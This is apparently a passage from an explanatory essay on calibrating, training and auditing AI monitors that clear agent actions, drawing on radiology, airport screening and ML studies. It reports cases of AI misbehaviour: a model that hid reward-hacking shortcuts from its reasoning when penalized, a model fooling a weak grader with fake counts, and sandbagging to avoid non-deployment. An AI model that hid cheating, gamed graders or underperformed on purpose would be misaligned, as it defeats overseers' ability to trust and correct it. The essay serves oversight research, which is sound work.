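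Confidence that is reliable for one kind of activity may also be unreliable for another. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a safety filter that sends its doubtful cases to a person or a stronger model. Without calibration training, the filter's confidence shifted between kinds of input, and a threshold tuned in advance would have sent most cases for review. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted corrections to models' confidence on one task and applied them to another. One standard correction did harm in 34% of these transfers. Fitting a simpler correction on 16 labeled examples from the new task reduced that to 9%.

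That remedy suits tasks where errors are common. Sixteen dismissed actions chosen at random would almost certainly all be harmless, so the company would need far more labels or planted harmful examples.

### "Probably benign"

Even if the probability is well calibrated, someone who reads "cleared, 3% chance of harm" still has to decide whether 3% is a lot and what to do about it, and a colleague may decide differently. Security analysts have the same difficulty with their alert scores, which *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes as unconnected to the consequences of the decisions they inform.

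Radiologists have settled both questions in advance for one kind of doubtful finding. BI-RADS, a widely used system for reporting breast scans, has a category 3, "probably benign", for findings with at most a 2% chance of cancer. A woman with such a finding normally returns for imaging after six, 12 and 24 months instead of having a biopsy right away. The radiologist can reclassify the finding as benign if it hasn't changed after two years, but recommends a biopsy if it grows or starts to look suspicious.

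The 2% is based on how often similar findings turned out to be cancer in past cases, not on how sure a particular radiologist feels. Lee, Talati and colleagues (2018) explain in *BI-RADS 3* that radiologists should use the category only after a full diagnostic workup, and mainly for a few specific findings, such as a single solid mass with smooth edges and no calcium deposits. Radiologists shouldn't use it for findings they can't interpret.

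RSNA's *Six-month Follow-up Appropriate for BI-RADS 3 Findings on Mammography* (2020) tested the figure with data from a US registry. Of 43,628 women whose findings radiologists put in category 3 after a recall from screening, 810 (1.86%) had cancer within two years. Doctors diagnosed most of the cancers at or just after the six-month visit. Over the two years, radiologists downgraded the findings of 81% of the women to benign or normal, and 11% had a biopsy.

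The 1.86% rate applies only to women like those in the study, none of whom had a history of breast cancer. Among women with such a history, the rate was as high as 15% in preliminary data. The study also left out 108,811 women without enough follow-up. For about 64,000 of them, too little time had passed. Outcomes for the other 44,000 or so are missing for other reasons and might have differed from those of the women included.

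Because the category has a fixed meaning, researchers can use outcomes to argue about the follow-up schedule. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites large follow-up datasets in which only about 0.2% of women in category 3 had cancer at six months and 0.39% at two years. It also notes that some screening programs now allow a first follow-up at 12 months. Wendie Berg, who led the registry study, draws the opposite conclusion from the cancers found around six months. Researchers could not have this argument about dismissals labeled "3%" if each label rested on different evidence and nobody recorded the outcomes.

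Tsegai and colleagues instructed their security triage system to reserve a confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts directly supported by evidence, such as a positive explanation of why the activity was benign. An analyst who sees 0.8 should therefore know what kind of evidence supports the verdict, but not how often such verdicts are wrong.

A company could define a category for agent actions more completely. "Probably authorized," for example, might mean that at most one in 500 of these actions is unwanted. The monitor could use the category only for reversible actions closely related to the user's request. The system would then keep a backup for 30 days, list the action in the developer's next daily summary, and close the case if nobody objected. The category should exclude actions that can't be undone. Radiologists can wait six months because they can usually still treat a cancer they find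 then, but a leaked password may do damage within minutes.

### When everything is "probably" fine

The main objection to a middle category is that people will use it to avoid deciding. Lee and colleagues write that radiologists who are unsure what to do with a finding often overuse category 3. In one ultrasound study they describe, radiologists put 14.6% of screening exams in that category. When the researchers reread the exams using set criteria, they moved 225 patients to another category, 213 to benign and 12 to suspicious. Most of the misclassified patients faced unnecessary follow-up, and a few should have had a biopsy sooner.

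Radiologists also use the category heavily in ordinary practice. Elezaby, Mao and colleagues found in *Utilization and Cancer Yield of Probably Benign Assessment Category* that US radiologists assigned it in 15.5% of about three million diagnostic mammograms. Among the women with enough follow-up, 0.91% had cancer. The category allows a rate of up to 2%, so a lower rate isn't a mistake in itself, but it is consistent with the suspicion that radiologists put many plainly benign findings there. The odds of cancer were also about four times as high for findings with calcium deposits, so the category included findings with quite different risks.

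Practice varies widely between hospitals too. *Breast lesions classified as probably benign (BI-RADS 3) on magnetic resonance imaging* (Spick, Bickel and colleagues, 2017) reports that the share of MRI cases in category 3 ranged from 1.2% to 24.3% across 11 studies, although differences between the patients probably explain some of that. *Understanding BI-RADS Category 3* (Fazeli, Stepenosky and colleagues, 2025) describes misuse and confusion despite decades of guidance.

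Overuse matters more because people tend to stop following up. In a study cited by Lee and colleagues, 83% of patients came back at six months, 76% at 12 months and 54% at 24 months. If a monitor adds 50 "probably authorized" actions to a developer's daily summary, the developer will probably stop reading it.

Better information can shrink the middle category. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which that category's share of diagnostic mammograms fell from 33.3% to 16.4% over three years, largely because three-dimensional imaging let radiologists recognize normal tissue. The share of suspicious findings did not change. If a monitor's middle category keeps growing, the monitor may lack a fact that would settle many of the cases, such as whether a branch has a backup.

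The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) adds the outcomes of category 3 findings to its basic audit for breast imaging practices, so radiologists will also have to check their use of the category more closely. A company should likewise track how many dismissals its monitor puts in the middle category and how many of those turn out to be harmful. In the earlier example of a million agent actions, auto mode flagged and then cleared 81,000. If it put 15% of those in a middle category, the company would have about 12,000 cases to follow up, so software would have to do most of the checking.

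### A report on a week of dismissals

A report on a batch of anomalies should show a manager which ones the monitor cleared and why, how much harm may remain, and what the company will do about it. All the numbers in the example below are invented.

> The monitor read 240,000 agent actions this week, blocking 800 and clearing 239,200. It did not read another 90,000 file edits. It never flagged 219,200 of the cleared actions. It flagged the other 20,000 and then cleared them: 12,800 because the user had asked for that exact action, 6,000 because the action was easy to undo, and 1,200 because a related remark seemed to give permission. Reviewers read 400 randomly chosen actions from the 1,200 and confirmed that four were harmful, which suggests about 12 harmful actions in that group (95% interval: 5 to 27). The monitor's own probabilities of harm for the group add up to only three harmful actions.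 Reviewers found no harm in 300 of the other flagged actions or in 300 of the never-flagged ones, but samples this small can't rule out about 190 harmful actions in the first group and 2,200 in the second. Reviewers caught 16 of 20 planted cases, so all these estimates and limits may need to be about a quarter higher. Three of the four confirmed errors were force-pushes, so from Monday the monitor will ask the user before any force-push they have not explicitly requested.

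The reasons for clearing show where to act. The 1,200 actions with inferred permission make up only 0.5% of those cleared, but they include all four confirmed errors, and one new rule would have stopped three of them. The report also shows that the company knows least about the never-flagged group. That group could contain far more undetected harm than the others, so extra random reviews there would narrow the estimate most.

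The specimen report leaves out the monitor's average confidence, which could be just as high in a week when the monitor missed every harmful action. It counts the 90,000 unread file edits because otherwise a manager might assume the error estimates covered them.

If an AI model reads the sample instead of people, the report also needs that model's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting the raw result for the model's mistakes and giving an interval that includes the uncertainty about how often it makes them. The usual correction is

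h = (f + s₀ − 1) / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)

Here h is the estimated share of harmful items, f is the share of the sample that the AI reader flags as harmful, s₁ is the share of harmful items it flags, and s₀ is the share of harmless items it passes. If the reader flags 0.3% of the sample, and it flags 70% of harmful items and passes 99.8% of harmless ones, the corrected estimate is about 0.14%. If it passes only 99.7% of harmless items, the estimate falls to zero, because false alarms alone would account for all the flagged items.

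## Training a monitor to disclose its doubts

A company can try to train its monitor to recognize doubtful dismissals and report them honestly. This training needs examples of dismissals that turned out to be wrong, which are scarce because people mostly investigate what the monitor flags.

### Learning only from what gets flagged

In 2000 the computer scientists David Helmbold, Nicholas Littlestone and Philip Long studied this problem under the name "apple tasting". Someone sorting apples finds out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it. In the formal version, revisited in *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023), a learner predicts 0 or 1 for each item in turn and sees the true label only after predicting 1. For a monitor, 1 means flagging an item for a person to investigate, and 0 means dismissing it. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) counts a wrong 0 as a mistake, even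 though the learner gets no sign of it.

Suppose agents take a great many kinds of action and exactly one kind is always harmful. A monitor that always learned the truth could clear everything until the harmful kind appeared, and it would make only one mistake. With one-sided feedback, it could go on clearing that kind forever. To avoid this, it has to flag some actions that it believes are harmless. It might, for example, send each kind of action to a person the kth time that kind appears. Over T actions, this means at most T/k needless checks and fewer than k misses, so the total number of mistakes is at most

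T/k + k

This is smallest when k is √T. For 10,000 actions, that means asking at the 100th appearance, with up to about 100 needless checks and 100 misses. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a check, asking at the tenth appearance is better, with up to 1,000 needless checks but fewer than ten misses.

Raman and colleagues show that the square root also arises in other tasks. With one-sided feedback, the number of mistakes the best learner makes over T items either stays below a fixed limit, grows like √T, or grows like T. With full feedback, the √T case disappears. On some tasks, therefore, a learner that is always told the correct answer eventually stops making mistakes, while one that is told only after flagging an item keeps making them. This result assumes that some rule available to the learner judges every item correctly, which won't be true in real monitoring. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*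 (2026) considers a learner that can choose which item to judge next, as an offline monitor could with a week of transcripts. Even this learner gets no feedback on the items it dismisses.

One-sided feedback can also make a monitor more lenient over time. Users complain when a monitor blocks something they wanted, but they may never notice something it wrongly cleared. If a company trains its monitor only on complaints, every correction teaches it to clear more. The maintainers of Sigma's detection rules also became more lenient, adding exclusions about five times as often as they removed them.

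### Labels that people chose to collect

Checking some dismissed items helps only if people choose them well. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues described this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant would miss their trial only if the judge releases them. The judge may notice something that the records leave out, so released defendants may differ from detained ones with identical records. An algorithm that learns from the released defendants can therefore misjudge the others.

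Something similar happens when analysts reopen whichever dismissals look odd to them. Suppose an analyst opens 50 of 1,000 cleared force-pushes because the branch names look unfamiliar, and finds that ten were harmful. The 950 unopened ones contain another ten. If the monitor is trained on the analyst's labels but its input doesn't include the branch names, it will estimate that 20% of cleared force-pushes are harmful, when the true share is 2%.

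Statisticians can correct for uneven selection, but only if every case had some chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this condition often fails, because cases that experts find easy to screen out never get labels. Using the algorithm's own confidence to pick cases doesn't solve this, since nobody can measure how accurate the algorithm is on cases without labels.

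*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates under two assumptions. Among items with the same recorded facts, whether an item has a label must not depend on whether it is harmful. Every item's chance of being labeled must also exceed some minimum. A company can meet both conditions by randomly selecting dismissed items to label, at a rate above zero for every group. It can then give each labeled item the same weight in training that it would have in an audit.

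However, random checks produce very few examples of rare harm. Most harmful training examples would have to come from confirmed alarms and planted cases, so the monitor would mainly learn to doubt actions that resemble known harms. Random checks would teach it more about milder problems, such as an agent going beyond its task.

### Learning from a pile with few labels

A company can also use unlabeled items. In positive-unlabeled learning, a model trains on known examples of one class and a mixed set of unlabeled ones. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used this method to find false alarms among the runs that agent monitors had flagged. Between 39% and 58% of the alarms were false, depending on the monitor and the data. In each of four tests, the researchers had 40 known-safe runs that the monitor had passed, plus unlabeled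 alarms.

Those 40 runs are a biased guide to false alarms because the monitor passed them, whereas it flagged the false alarms. Yan and colleagues therefore shifted the model's internal representation of the safe runs towards the boundary between passed and flagged runs. They also weakened the training signal that pushed an alarm down the list when that alarm was plausibly safe. Finally, they combined the rankings of several models and adjusted the result using similarities among the alarms.

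The four tests contained 510 alarms, 239 of them false. The table shows how many false alarms reviewers would find at the top of each list.

| Alarms reviewed | Random order | Monitor's own score | Yan and colleagues' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 13 | 12 | 23 |
| 52 | 24 | 24 | 37 |
| 104 | 49 | 50 | 65 |

The monitors' own scores separated false alarms from real ones no better than chance, so adjusting their thresholds would not have helped. The new ranking did much better with only 40 labeled runs per test. It also beat a small language model that judged each alarm afresh and found 18 false alarms in the first 27.

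To find wrong dismissals instead of wrong alarms, a company would have to reverse the roles, using confirmed harmful actions as the labeled examples and dismissed items as the unlabeled ones. The bias would reverse too, because the known harmful actions would mostly be ones the monitor could detect, while the company is looking for ones the monitor missed. Labels would also be harder to get, since safe runs are plentiful but Anthropic's test of auto mode had only 52 real overeager actions.

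The more serious difference is that false alarms were common in Yan and colleagues' study. They made up almost half of all alarms, so even a perfect ranking could have found only about 2.1 times as many as a random one. The study's ranking found 1.8 times as many in the first 27 alarms, which is close to the limit but doesn't show whether the method could pick out one harmful action among thousands. Misranking an alarm also does less damage, because people still have every alarm in their queue.

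### Paying for an honest 3%

Once a company has labels, it needs a training score that rewards honest probabilities. A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Two common rules set penalties for a reported chance of harm q:

squared error = (q − a)²

logarithmic penalty = −a ln q − (1 − a) ln(1 − q)

Here a is 1 if the item proves harmful and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives the expected penalty for an item that truly has a 3% chance of being harmful.

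| Reported chance of harm | Squared error | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0300 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.0299 | 0.208 |
| 1% | 0.0295 | 0.148 |
| 3% | 0.0291 | 0.135 |
| 10% | 0.0340 | 0.171 |

Both rules give an honest report of 3% a lower average penalty than a report of zero, but under the squared error the difference is only 0.0009. Reporting 47% when the true risk is 50% adds the same penalty, because the squared error depends only on the distance between the two numbers. For a reviewer, those mistakes are very different, because a dismissal with a 3% chance of harm may deserve a look and one with no chance of harm never does.

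The logarithmic rule depends much more on the ratio between the numbers. Reporting 0.1% instead of 3% raises the penalty by 0.073, about 40 times as much as reporting 47% instead of 50%. The infinite penalty is awkward in training because a single confident error could outweigh everything else the monitor has learned. A company can cap the penalty by treating any report below, say, 0.01% as 0.01%, but the monitor then has no reason to distinguish between risks below that floor.

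Even the logarithmic rule offers little incentive when an item's chance of harm is one in 7,800. The company can strengthen the signal by training on a set with many more harmful items than the real pile, but the monitor will then overstate the risk in use. To correct this, the company converts each probability into odds and multiplies:

real odds = reported odds × (odds of harm in the pile ÷ odds of harm in training)

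If a tenth of the training items were harmful but only one in 7,800 items in the pile is, a reported 50% chance of harm should be corrected to about 0.12%, or one in 870. That is still nine times the average for the pile, so the item belongs near the top of a review queue. The correction assumes that harmful items in training resemble real ones, which may not be true of planted cases.

### What calibration rewards achieved

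Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model with a scoring rule as part of its reward. Developers usually train models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and gets a reward for correct ones. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues had the model also state its confidence q, and changed the reward to

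reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports p, the expected reward works out as p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic penalty can undo this. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. The model could do better by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero. A monitor might learn to give absurd verdicts with zero confidence for the same reason. The company can avoid this by having the monitor report only the probability of harm and using a separate rule to turn that number into a verdict. The logarithmic penalty is then safe to use because the monitor has no answer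 to choose.

The main experiment used a model with seven billion parameters and questions that required facts from several paragraphs. The researchers had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model could not always know the answer. The expected calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after training with the new reward. Accuracy was only slightly lower with the new reward, at 62.1% instead of 63.0%. On mathematics problems, the new reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

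Asking for doubts without rewarding honesty reduced error much less. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, the error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis. A company that only adds "mention any doubts" to its monitor's instructions should therefore expect little improvement.

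The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of question. On six sets that the model had not trained on, the average error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. That is a large gain, but an average error of 21 percentage points is still far too big for deciding which dismissals to review. On those sets, the model gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, whereas the ordinarily trained model did no better than chance.

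Damani and colleagues cite two earlier projects that also trained models with scoring rules. One project used a capped version of the logarithmic penalty. Neither project also rewarded correct answers, so a large model could have learned to answer wrongly on purpose and report zero confidence.

All of this training used questions with known answers, and the model got more than a third of them wrong, so it had plenty of its own errors to learn from. A monitor whose dismissals are wrong once in thousands of cases would have almost none unless the company planted them.

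### A monitor that shows everything, or nothing

Scoring the probabilities doesn't settle which items the monitor should surface. Suppose the company lets the monitor choose, giving it a reward b for each surfaced item that proves harmful and a penalty d for each that proves harmless. The monitor gains by surfacing an item when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × d, or

p > d / (b + d)

If the company sets no penalty, the threshold is zero and the monitor surfaces everything, because every item has some chance of being harmful. If the penalty equals the reward, the threshold is 50%. The monitor should already have flagged any item with at least a 50% chance of being harmful, so it surfaces almost none of its dismissals.

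In the earlier example with a potential loss of $10,000, a review was worthwhile if the chance of harm was above about one in 1,700. To get that threshold, the reward has to be about 1,700 times the penalty. This imbalance may make training hard. Disclosing items right at the threshold brings, on average, about 1,700 small penalties for each large reward, so a monitor that gets no reward early on could learn to stay silent.

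Reviewers' mistakes also train the monitor to stay silent. If reviewers wrongly agree that a surfaced item was harmless, the monitor is penalised for a justified doubt. In Wu and colleagues' test tasks, a command such as "make migrate" looked harmless but deleted tables. If reviewers read only the command, training would teach the monitor to stop mentioning harms that people can't see for themselves. The company should base the reward on what actually happened, for example by running the command in a sealed copy of the workspace.

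If the monitor must choose exactly 20 of its dismissals to show people each week, it can't surface everything and gains nothing by holding back. The company can reward it for each one confirmed as harmful, with larger rewards for severe cases, and not penalize it for harmless ones. People can't tell from this quota whether this week's dismissals are riskier than last week's, so the monitor still needs to report its probabilities.

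### When Google penalized what a model wrote

Google once penalized disclosure in training by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the company applied its penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, such as by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The model was doing tasks itself rather than monitoring another model.

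*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

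If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement, even though unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for similar accidents ("CoT" stands for chain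 of thought, the model's written reasoning). It warns that selecting against the cheating people observe may only push a model towards cheating that they miss.

A monitor could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a company finds that its monitor writes "the user may not have meant this" and then clears the action anyway. If the company penalizes that combination, the monitor might flag more of these actions, as intended, or it might clear them just as often and leave out the remark. In the second case, the company would lose the recorded reasons that could have helped a reviewer find the mistake. It is safer to penalize wrong verdicts and leave the written doubt out of the score.

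### Rewarding admissions separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) reports a test of a method that rewards disclosure directly. After the model completes its task, it receives a further message requesting a "confession", which lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate grading model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the task, so a model that cheated can admit it without reducing that reward.

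OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not just those with violations, so it isn't a false negative rate as the term was used earlier. For example, if the model had broken instructions in 40% of cases, it would have failed to admit 11% of its violations.

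Confessions became more accurate even when the grader was poor. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of exact lengths. The grader, a weak model that counted badly, judged both the text and the confession. The model learned to fool the grader by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. During training, the grader got worse at judging the text, but the model came to admit nearly all of its failures.

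*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why a model that cheats might still admit it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. It will then earn more reward on average by cheating. When the model has to report on what it did, it could try to trick the grader again, or it could simply point to the line where it cheated. If that evidence convinces the grader more than half the time, the model will earn more reward on average by reporting honestly.

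The argument is weaker when the model reports that nothing is wrong, because a grader has to go through the whole task again to check a denial, whereas it can check an admission by looking at one line. If a monitor writes "I have no doubts about this dismissal", the grader has to review the dismissal from scratch, as a person would.

In a newer training run, Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became much more likely to say plainly that it had broken an instruction. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model had been told that its makers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay below 50%.

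They also gave confessions to another AI that was looking for particular behavior in the model. In many tests, that AI did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning, though the confession sometimes helped. Some of the tests were a poor fit for confessions because they were about what had influenced an answer, not whether the model had done anything wrong. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer people's questions honestly and still leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

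Monitors pose a harder problem than the models in these experiments. OpenAI found that when confessions failed, the model was usually confused and hadn't recognized its mistake. Most of auto mode's known misses look like the same kind of failure. If asked "did you make a mistake?", it would probably answer no because it hadn't recognized one.

The company can ask about things the monitor is in a position to know, such as which of the user's words gave permission, which facts the monitor assumed without checking, and whether any search found nothing. A grader can compare each answer with the session record without knowing whether the action was harmful, so this part of the training can cover far more dismissals than people could review. OpenAI's grader likewise needed no labels showing whether the model had really complied. A final open question, such as what else a reviewer should know, would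 let the monitor report problems that the company didn't foresee.

### A training recipe

A company could combine these methods in the sequence below. Researchers have tested several of the steps on other tasks, but nobody has published a test of the whole sequence on an agent monitor.

1. Record every dismissal with its evidence and reason, then have people label a random sample without seeing the verdict. Every group of dismissals needs some chance of selection. Cervical laboratories and Farahat have used random samples to measure errors, but not to train an agent monitor.

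2. Add confirmed harmful alarms and planted cases to the training set, and keep some kinds of harm out of it for later testing. Yan and colleagues' method could help rank the unlabeled dismissals so that people know where to look for more examples. They tested it only on alarms.

3. Train the monitor to state a probability of harm, using a capped logarithmic penalty, and correct the result for the extra harmful cases in the training set. Damani and colleagues tested the squared-error version on questions with known answers. The logarithmic version is untested for monitors.

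4. After each verdict, ask for a separate disclosure of assumptions, missing facts and judgment calls. Score it only for accuracy and completeness, and keep that score out of the reward for the verdict. OpenAI tested this separation on a model reporting its own misconduct.

5. Give the monitor a fixed weekly quota of dismissals to surface, and reward it for the confirmed harm it finds. This step is untested.

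6. Before training starts, check exactly which text each grader can see, so that no penalty reaches the monitor's written reasoning or its disclosures. During training, track how often the monitor expresses doubt about a fixed set of doubtful cases. Google's two runs support keeping the penalty away from the reasoning, although neither involved a monitor.

7. Draw a new random sample after each round of training. The retrained monitor will dismiss different items, so the old labels no longer describe its mistakes.

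## Checking that the disclosure is complete and acted on

If a monitor chooses which doubts to disclose, people can't tell from its reports what it left out, so someone else has to compare the reports with what it did. They also have to check that people acted on the reports, because a company can know about its monitor's mistakes for years without correcting them.

### What an auditor needs

An audit starts with a log that the monitor cannot edit and that records every verdict, including dismissals. The system that sends items to the monitor should write this log, since a monitor that kept its own records could omit or reword some of them. Each entry needs to include the item, the time, the monitor's version, the evidence it received, its verdict and reason, and whether a person saw the item.

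A hash function can make later changes to the log visible. It turns any text into a short code, and changing one character of the text gives a different code. The system calculates a code for each entry and includes the previous entry's code in the calculation:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If somebody alters entry 500, the codes from that entry onwards no longer match. The company has to send the latest code to the auditor regularly, because otherwise whoever altered the entry could recalculate those codes.

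A log that nobody has altered can still be incomplete, so the auditor should compare it with a separate count of activity. In the earlier example of a weekly report, the monitor read 240,000 actions and left 90,000 file edits unread. The platform that runs the agents should therefore have recorded 330,000 actions that week. If it recorded 340,000, the auditor needs to find out what happened to the other 10,000.

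The auditor then draws a random sample from the log, using the sample sizes and weights discussed earlier. If the monitor drew the sample, it could pick its safest dismissals. Reviewers judge the sampled items without seeing the monitor's verdicts.

The company also needs to record who took charge of each finding, what they changed, and whether the change worked in a later test. Otherwise it could find the same error every month and count each discovery as a success for the audit.

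### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Random samples seldom contain the worst harms, so an auditor also needs seeded cases. Airports have long used these in threat image projection, the software mentioned earlier that adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Many airports score screeners by the share of these weapons they catch and use the scores to decide who needs more training.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether these scores predict how well screeners find real weapons. They analyzed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The airport had also run 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught the item in 79% of these tests. A score one standard deviation higher on the projected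 images went with 46% higher odds of catching the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

But screeners found a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items, so the scores overstated their performance. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, offer a likely reason. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and the ratings implied that 34% of such images were unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. Others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share of unrealistic images was 65% when the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, but 8% when it had added it to a bag.

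Seeded cases for AI monitors can also be too easy to spot. A stolen password planted in a session about fixing a typo is as conspicuous as the gun on the purse. Auto mode missed a larger share of real overeager actions than of synthetic data leaks, although these are different kinds of harm. A company should therefore treat its catch rate on seeded cases as a best-case estimate.

The auditor can make its tests more realistic by copying the airport's covert tests. A security engineer could hide instructions in a file that an agent will read during its normal work, with a fake password as bait. If the agent leaks the password, its whole session is genuine, and the auditor can see whether the monitor noticed.

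Seeded cases also become less useful as they are reused. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least a tenth of its fictional threats each year, but screeners' scores still rose, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognize the images. A monitor could learn to recognize seeded cases much faster than screeners if the company trained it on them. The auditor should keep some cases secret from the people who train the monitor and retire them after use.

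A useful test also takes more cases than a company might expect. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted cases, as in the specimen report, their true catch rate on such cases could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The airport needed about 100 projected images per person to tell better screeners from worse ones with modest reliability, and nearly twice as many by the end, when screeners' scores differed less. A reviewer who reads 20 dismissed items a week would need more than three years to see 100 planted cases at the airport's rate of 2.9%, or 25 weeks if one item in five were planted.

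An auditor can follow a planted case through the whole process as well. Suppose a monitor dismisses 100 planted harmful actions, then surfaces 50 of them as doubtful. Reviewers recognize 30 of those as harmful, and the company fixes the cause of 24. The share that leads to a correction is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24

Perfect reviewers would raise this to 40%. If the company fixed nothing, it would be zero however good the monitor and reviewers were.

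### Asking a second AI

A second AI could audit far more dismissals than people can, but it may only repeat what it reads. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested this in a simulated six-step supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. An AI agent handled each step and filed a report. In half the runs, Arslan introduced a fault, either a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. A different AI model then read the reports and judged whether there was a fault and where it had entered.

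In 7,996 faultless runs where every agent had stayed silent, the auditor made no allegations. When an agent had raised a false alarm in a faultless run, the auditor often endorsed it, blaming an innocent party in 34.4% of these runs when the agents were GPT-4.1 Mini and in 62.6% when they were Claude Haiku 4.5.

The correct answer in the 7,996 runs was to report no fault, so that result alone doesn't show that the auditor overlooks faults. Better evidence comes from faulty runs in which no agent had named the right step. When the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, an auditor that read their reports found the right step 4.1% of the time, well below the 20% expected from guessing among the five possible steps. When the same auditor read the original documents from those runs, it found the right step 60.3% of the time.

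Arslan then deleted only the clause in which each agent named the step it suspected. The auditor's accuracy in these runs rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. Where an agent had suspected the right step, however, the deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. If p is the share of runs in which the agents' suspicions are wrong, hiding them improves overall accuracy when

41.2 × p > 14.7 × (1 − p)

or when p is above about 26%.

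A monitor's dismissals are wrong far less often than that, but the purpose of the audit is to find the ones that are. The company should therefore hide the monitor's verdicts from the auditor and accept some extra mistakes on the correct dismissals, even though the auditor would be right more often overall by reading the verdicts and agreeing with them. This trade-off may not always arise. In a second simulation, of software delivery, hiding the agents' suspicions raised accuracy by 48 to 61 percentage points where the suspicions were wrong and did not clearly lower it where they were right.

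Arslan's auditors relied on the agents' suspicions even though they were all different models from the agents, which is a common suggestion for making an audit independent. More capable auditors also relied on them. In the runs where no GPT-4.1 Mini agent had named the right step, GPT-5 found it 5.0% of the time with the suspicions and 28.1% without them. Claude Sonnet 5 found it 13.5% of the time with them and 52.5% without.

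Independent evidence made a much bigger difference. The second AI should therefore get the original session and the command's actual effects, without the monitor's summary. Tsegai and colleagues' security test supports this, since separate investigations by a single model caught most of the attacks that one approach had dismissed. A different model is still worth using because it may not share all of the monitor's blind spots.

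The auditor's instructions can mislead it too. Arslan first used instructions stating that someone had introduced a fault. The auditor accepted this claim in 62.3% or 83.3% of the faultless runs where the agents had been silent, depending on the agents' model. A company should tell its auditor that there may be nothing to find.

An AI auditor's earlier work in a session can also change its standards. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three open-weight models to check solutions to mathematics problems. In some tests, the session already contained an exchange in which the model had audited a different solution and then responded to a request to repair it. This lowered the false alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated exchange of similar length. The drop appeared in all 15 combinations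 of model and wording.

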